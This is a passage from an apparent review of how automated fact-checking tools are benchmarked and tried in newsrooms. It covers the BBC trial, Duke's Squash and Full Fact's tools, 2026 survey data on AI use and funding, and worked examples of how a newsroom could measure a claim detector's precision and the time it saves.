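The time a system could save therefore depends on which step it speeds up. A fact-checker in Kazakhstan spent about half an hour writing each article and another half hour editing and publishing it. Software that instantly wrote a perfect draft would save that person roughly half an hour per claim, which would hardly matter for a claim that had already waited three days for a ministry's reply.

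Primary sources are a problem partly because some are missing or out of date. In 2020, a fact-checker in Kenya told Juneja and Mitra that the latest national health survey, from 2014, was too old to use. Other fact-checkers described official data published as PDFs or photographs of tables, which software may be unable to read. A benchmark that provides a knowledge store doesn't measure how well a tool handles these difficulties.

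Hüsünbeyi and colleagues designed their six evidence types with Warren and colleagues' findings in mind. The types separate official records from media reports, so they could support a score that rewards a system for finding the original record. So far, though, they cover only evidence from finished fact-checks.

Harm and reach are harder to label because they can conflict. Editors told Juneja and Mitra that they prioritize claims that could cause serious harm, but avoid false claims that few people have seen, since a fact-check could spread them further. Micallef and colleagues' interviewee in Kazakhstan had stopped relying on reach alone after finding that some less widespread claims were still important to check. The 2020 CheckThat! annotators judged a tweet's possible harm from its text, without knowing how far the tweet would spread. A useful test would have to record how widely each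 claim had spread when the editor decided whether to check it, because the right decision could be different a day later.

Legal risk matters most to people who check articles before publication. One of them told Juneja and Mitra that part of the job was to protect the publisher from lawsuits. For that purpose, wrongly confirming that a named person committed a crime is far worse than wrongly marking the sentence as needing another source. Macro-F1 does not account for this difference. VeriTaS does penalise a reversed verdict more than an undecided one, but it treats a mistake about a person's criminal record the same as a mistake about a harmless subject. Judging legal risk also requires knowing each country's law, so lawyers may be better suited to it than a benchmark.

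Replicability would be easier to test. AVeriTeC's annotators and the raters in its 2024 campaign already chose verdicts from recorded evidence alone. Organisers could also give a fact-checker the system's list of searches and links, then measure how long it takes to confirm the verdict or find a mistake. This would take more work than automatic scoring, but a few dozen claims per system might be enough to reveal large differences between systems.

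### When it makes sense to test one step

Developers can reasonably reply to complaints about missing needs that a benchmark isolates one step on purpose. A test of claim matching, for example, is not meant to measure legal risk. When a complete system gives a wrong verdict, readers cannot tell from the score alone whether it failed to find the evidence or misread it. Usmanova and colleagues had to test with gold evidence as well to separate the two. A narrow test is also cheaper to run and easier to repeat.

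Das, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *The state of human-centered NLP technology for fact-checking* that the field, which began by testing single components, increasingly needs to test the whole process. One reason is that errors accumulate. Suppose a system finds adequate evidence for 80% of claims, reaches the right verdict on 80% of those, and writes a usable explanation for 80% of those verdicts. Each step looks fairly good, but the system completes all three for only 51% of claims (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

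The defence is strongest when fact-checkers do the tested step in the same form and can quickly check the result. Claim matching comes close, because the fact-checker and the system both start with a post, and the fact-checker can easily confirm a match. A better score should therefore save time even if nothing else in the newsroom changes.

The defence is weaker for tests that ask systems to predict verdicts from gold evidence, because fact-checkers never receive such evidence. These tests can help developers find out why a system fails, but a high score does not show that the system would save fact-checkers any work.

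Fact-checkers already have a verdict and a set of sources when they start writing an article, so the article-writing task at CheckThat! 2026 tested a real step in their work. But its scoring rewarded systems for listing documents they had not used. Organisers could fix this by improving the scoring, without adding other steps to the test.

Organisers could also test separately whether a system can identify whom to contact and what to ask, without requiring it to contact anyone. They could take published fact-checks that relied on an interview, give the system only the documents that were available beforehand, and ask it what is missing and who could supply it. Fact-checkers would then judge whether the suggested person and question were sensible. The claims that Vlachos and Riedel discarded in 2014 because their verdicts depended on personal communications would be suitable.

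## What happens when tools are tried in newsrooms?

Researchers can interview fact-checkers to learn what they want from a tool, but they need trials to find out whether the tool provides it. Few trials with working journalists have been published, and those are small. Most evidence about tools in daily use comes from the organisations that build them.

### Eleven journalists at the BBC

*Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (Miranda, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which 11 BBC journalists used a system that checks claims against a large collection of news articles. A journalist typed in a claim, and within about two seconds the system found the closest sentences and sorted them into columns for those that supported the claim, refuted it or were merely related to it. Each column showed up to five sentences, and an overall verdict appeared underneath. The neural network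 that sorted the sentences came from University College London's system, which had finished second in the 2018 FEVER shared task. The network was trained on FEVER's Wikipedia claims.

The trial covered 67 claims and 488 sentences. The journalists marked whether each sentence was relevant and whether its label was right, then judged the overall verdict:

| What the journalists judged | "Supports" | "Refutes" | "Other" | All |
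|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence is relevant | 71% | 69% | 49% | 59% |
| Sentence has the right label | 48% | 27% | 70% | 58% |
| Overall verdict is right | 56% | 26% | 31% | 42% |

The 58% accuracy reported in the paper's abstract is for predictions about single sentences. More than half of those sentences were in the "other" column, where the label commits the system to very little. The overall verdict, which a hurried user would look at first, was right for only 42% of the claims. Because there were only 67 claims, the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%. When the system answered "refuted", it was wrong about three times out of four.

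Poor searching explains part of this. Among the sentences the journalists considered relevant, 67% of the "supports" labels and 39% of the "refutes" labels were right. The journalists also wanted the system to handle dates better, since an old article may not be relevant to a claim in the present tense, which is about current events. FEVER was poor preparation for that because its evidence came from a single 2017 copy of Wikipedia.

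The journalists nevertheless found the system helpful and thought it had a lot of potential. They may have been right, but the trial didn't compare it with the search engine they would otherwise have used, or measure how long a check took with and without it. A current language model would almost certainly label the sentences better than a 2018 network, but a trial would still need to make those comparisons to show whether the system helps journalists.

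### When explanations persuade people

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 406 crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) and 27 journalists. The researchers simulated the AI system and used human-written explanations, some from Snopes, to imitate what a very good system might produce. Participants judged a news item, saw the system's rating, and judged the item again. Some saw only the rating, while others also saw either highlighted passages and a readability score or a short written explanation.

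The written explanations improved the crowdworkers' judgements but not the journalists'. They could also lead crowdworkers to trust the system blindly when its rating was wrong.

Journalists may gain less from an explanation because they already know how to assess a story. But 27 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports that both groups had higher median accuracy with written explanations, though individual results varied more. It is safer to say that the experiment did not establish a benefit for journalists than that it showed there was none.

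A more recent experiment looked at what people do when they can also read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each from fact-checking sites. For each claim, they saw a verdict from Qwen2.5 14B (a language model from 2024), the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

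Participants found the documents the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. Those who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, and those who trusted it less on the documents.

In pilot sessions, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to keep attention on the AI. The participants' interest in the documents suggests that a tool could be useful to some people for its search results alone. But that probably depends on where the sources appear. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the sources were ordinary links, and participants opened at least one only 22–28% of the time.

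Fact-checkers might behave differently from crowdworkers, since they have to cite their sources and defend their verdicts. The experiment also hid where the documents came from, which is one of the first things a fact-checker would want to know. None of these experiments used time saved as a main measure, although saving time is the usual argument for giving fact-checkers such tools.

### Squash and the shortage of fact-checks

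Duke University's Squash was meant to show fact-checks on screen while a politician was still speaking. It sent the audio to Google for transcription, used ClaimBuster to discard sentences without factual claims, and searched for a match among published fact-checks tagged with ClaimReview. If it found one, it displayed a summary. Squash was a live test of claim matching, since it never judged a claim itself.

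Squash displayed 14 relevant fact-checks and 20 irrelevant ones during the State of the Union address on 4 February 2020, according to *Squash report card* (Adair, 2020). The year before, it displayed only six relevant ones. In an early test, it matched a line about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about how long it takes to get a road permit, because both contained the word "years".

Squash used simpler matching than the best CheckThat! systems of 2020, but its task was also harder, because most sentences in a speech have no matching fact-check and a live system should show nothing for them. The Duke team solved this by adding a tool called Gardener, which let a human editor choose the best match or reject them all.

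*The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (Adair, 2021) describes other problems. The transcription turned a remark about a powerful storm that had swept through Iowa into "Armpit sweat through the last week". Even a good match could confuse viewers. Each summary stayed on screen for 15 seconds, and candidates in a debate might make two more claims in that time, so viewers could not tell whose statement was "False". The old fact-check might also cover a slightly different statement, so the team labelled it "Related fact-check".

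Squash often had nothing to show, which was the team's most frustrating problem. During one news conference by President Joe Biden, it found two matches in more than an hour. It worked best in national debates and party conventions, where it could draw on checks by PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and The Washington Post. The team estimated that it needed dozens of fact-checks for each candidate, which ruled out state and local events.

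Speech recognition and matching have improved much since then, but the supply of fact-checks has not. Ryan reports that The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after Glenn Kessler left in July 2025. A newer system could avoid the shortage by searching the web and reaching its own verdicts, but it would then broadcast verdicts that no fact-checker had seen. After the 2024 debate between Biden and Donald Trump, the Star Tribune's *Fact checks were prevalent during and after the Biden-Trump debate* reported Adair's view that automated on-screen fact-checking had largely failed, while attempts led by people required great speed.

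### Usage counts and benefits

Full Fact's software helps staff find claims to check, but journalists do the checking. It collects text from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media and splits it into sentences. A classifier based on BERT labels the type of claim in each sentence and removes those that fact-checkers can rarely use, such as predictions. This reduces hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands, which users can filter by topic. Another part looks for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. It now includes a generative model, which needs fewer examples to learn from and is therefore easier to adapt to new languages.

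Full Fact says on its website that over 40 organisations in 30 countries use its tools daily, and that they process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) gives a lower figure for that year, 29 organisations in 14 countries, without explaining the difference. Full Fact may have lost users or changed how it counts them. Organisations that pay for a licence presumably find the tools worth having, but these figures don't show how much time the tools save or how many important claims they find.

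Dozens of journalists received Duke's claim alerts by email every day, according to Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), but the Washington Post editor whom Juneja and Mitra interviewed had seldom found anything to check through them.

Full Fact has some evidence that comes closer to showing a benefit. It introduced the tools to 25 Arabic-speaking organisations, which reported that monitoring the media had become faster and simpler. Many began to monitor events live for the first time, and fact-checkers have published over 200 articles about claims found with the tools. But these are reports by users, and the fact-checkers might have found some of those claims without them.

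The tools also alerted fact-checkers to a claim that Britain has the world's 12th-largest "female health gap", then showed how widely people had repeated it. Full Fact's investigation led to corrections from the libraries of both houses of Parliament and from two medical journals, *The Lancet* and the *BMJ*. Finding every repeat of a claim is tedious for a small staff, so the software probably made a real difference. But Full Fact also credits its fact-checkers and its practice of requesting corrections, and one success can't show how often the tools help.

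Fact-checkers outside the English-speaking world are also building tools. In Brazil, Aos Fatos has a chatbot, Fátima, that answers the public's questions, and it is developing Busca Fatos, a newsroom tool for fact-checking live coverage. In Spain, Maldita has worked with Full Fact on software that uses language models to find and classify claims among millions of sentences. A newer version also estimates which false narratives could do the most harm, which benchmarks barely measure. Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), a summary of a conference where all three organisations spoke, describes these tools but gives no figures for their accuracy or the time they save. Fátima needs a stricter test than software that suggests claims to staff, because its mistakes reach readers directly.

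### AI and funding in 2026

Most fact-checking organisations now use AI in some form. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of these, 53% had made AI tools part of their work and another 28% had tested tools without adopting them. Only 5% did not use AI at all, down from 20% a year earlier.

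They mostly use it for research (77%) and translation (56%), followed by producing images, video or audio (37%) and writing or editing (31%). The survey did not list predicting verdicts as a separate use, although researchers have built many datasets to test it. The barriers organisations named most often were ethical or editorial concerns (54%), cost (49%), a lack of reliable tools (45%) and poor support for languages other than English (36%).

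Fact-checkers also expect less automation than some developers do. Only 6% of the organisations expected AI to take the lead in their work over the next three years, down from 13%. Nine months later, Caulfield forecast a mostly automated process. The organisations answered before the latest models appeared, so their expectations may have changed.

Language support was also an issue at GlobalFact, the annual conference of fact-checkers, in June 2026. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a test by Hibrid.info, a fact-checking organisation in Kosovo, which gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate. Alice refused more often and sometimes used Russian, especially on sensitive topics. The user's location could also affect the answers, so a newsroom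 in Pristina can't assume that the results of a test in London apply to it.

AI has also added to fact-checkers' workload. At Aos Fatos, 16% of the 619 claims checked in 2025 involved AI-generated content, up from 7% in 2024. Full Fact published four fact-checks involving suspected AI content in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025.

Fact-checkers have less money to pay for tools. Meta's programme supplied an average of 46% of the surveyed organisations' revenue in 2024 and 34% in 2025, while TikTok's share fell from 12% to 5%. In 2025, 38% of the organisations cut staff. Facebook also helped fund the development of the tool Squash.

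Claim-matching tools rely on published fact-checks, so these losses can make a tool less useful even if its software stays the same. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed in 2025 after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. In the survey, the share of organisations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56% in a year. A new climate rumour is therefore probably less likely to have a match than in 2024.

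### How a newsroom could test a claim detector

A newsroom considering a tool can test it on its own material. The safest way is to run the tool in the background for a few weeks while staff work as usual. The tool saves its output on the day each claim appears, and nobody reads that output until the fact-check is published. Arya and colleagues also used fresh claims when they tested RealTiCheck.

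Replaying old claims is quicker, but the tool may find the newsroom's own fact-checks of those claims, or its language model may have been trained on them. A newsroom can reduce these risks by choosing claims from after the model's training cutoff and replaying them in date order, adding each fact-check to the searchable archive only when the replay reaches its publication date.

Suppose a newsroom monitors 1,000 sentences a day, of which 20 deserve checking. The developer says that the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it flags 5% of the sentences that don't deserve checking:

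| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves checking | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Does not | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detector finds 18 of the 20 sentences worth checking, but 49 of its 67 flags are false alarms, so its precision is only 27% and its F1 is 0.41. On a test set in which half of the sentences were worth checking, the same detector would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. The scores differ only because sentences worth checking are rarer in the first set.

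Whether 49 false alarms are too many depends on what the newsroom does now. If reviewing a flag takes 30 seconds, reviewing all 67 takes about 34 minutes. An editor who currently reads all 1,000 sentences at six seconds each spends 100 minutes, so the tool would save more than an hour but miss two claims. An editor who currently skims for half an hour and finds ten of the 20 claims would save no time with the tool but would find eight more. The tool adds nothing if the newsroom can check only three claims a day and the editor already finds the best three.

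The newsroom should also ask how low the false-alarm rate can go, because reducing it from 5% to 1% would leave about ten false alarms a day instead of 49. Raising recall to 100% would add only two claims.

Missed claims are harder to count, because someone has to read the sentences that the tool did not flag. A random sample of 100 of the 933 unflagged sentences would contain neither of the two missed claims about 80% of the time. A better check would be for someone to read every sentence on a few chosen days, preferably without seeing which ones the tool flagged.

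### Measuring time and mistakes

A newsroom could test whether a tool speeds up the checking itself by randomly deciding, for each claim, whether the fact-checker may use it. If fact-checkers choose for themselves, they may use the tool mostly for easy claims, which would make it seem to save more time than it does. The newsroom should time each check from the choice of the claim to publication, including the time spent confirming the tool's output.

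The difficulty is that some fact-checks take an hour and others take weeks, which can hide a real saving. A common rule of thumb for the number of claims needed in each group is:

n = 16 × (standard deviation / time saved)²

Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how much checking times vary, is six hours and the tool saves one hour per check. The newsroom then needs 16 × 6², or 576, claims in each group, for a total of 1,152. Full Fact published about 643 fact-checks in 2025, so it would need nearly two years to run the trial, and the tool would be out of date by then.

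Timing a single step, such as the search for earlier fact-checks, is more practical. If search times vary by ten minutes and the tool saves five, 64 claims in each group are enough, which Full Fact could manage in about ten weeks. The newsroom would still have to watch for time lost later, for instance if a quick but poor search makes more work for the editor.

Counting mistakes requires a different procedure. For a sample of claims, fact-checkers would record a verdict before seeing the tool's output and a final one afterward. A colleague who doesn't know which verdict came first would decide which is right. Suppose the tool leads fact-checkers to correct six wrong verdicts in 100 claims but also to abandon two right ones. Four more verdicts would be right overall, but the newsroom might still reject the tool if one of the two new mistakes was a false accusation of a crime.

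This procedure also measures over-reliance, or how often people follow the tool when it is wrong. A good tool may make too few errors in a few weeks to measure this, so the newsroom could add practice claims with deliberately wrong output, as long as it tells staff beforehand that the test includes some and keeps them out of publication.

Many organisations are too small to do all this alone. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 35% had five or fewer full-time employees. But 58% already worked with partners at least once a month, and newsrooms that share a language could pool their claims and split the work. They should still report results separately for each newsroom, since a tool that saves time for a newsroom with a large archive of fact-checks may find almost nothing for one that has just started.
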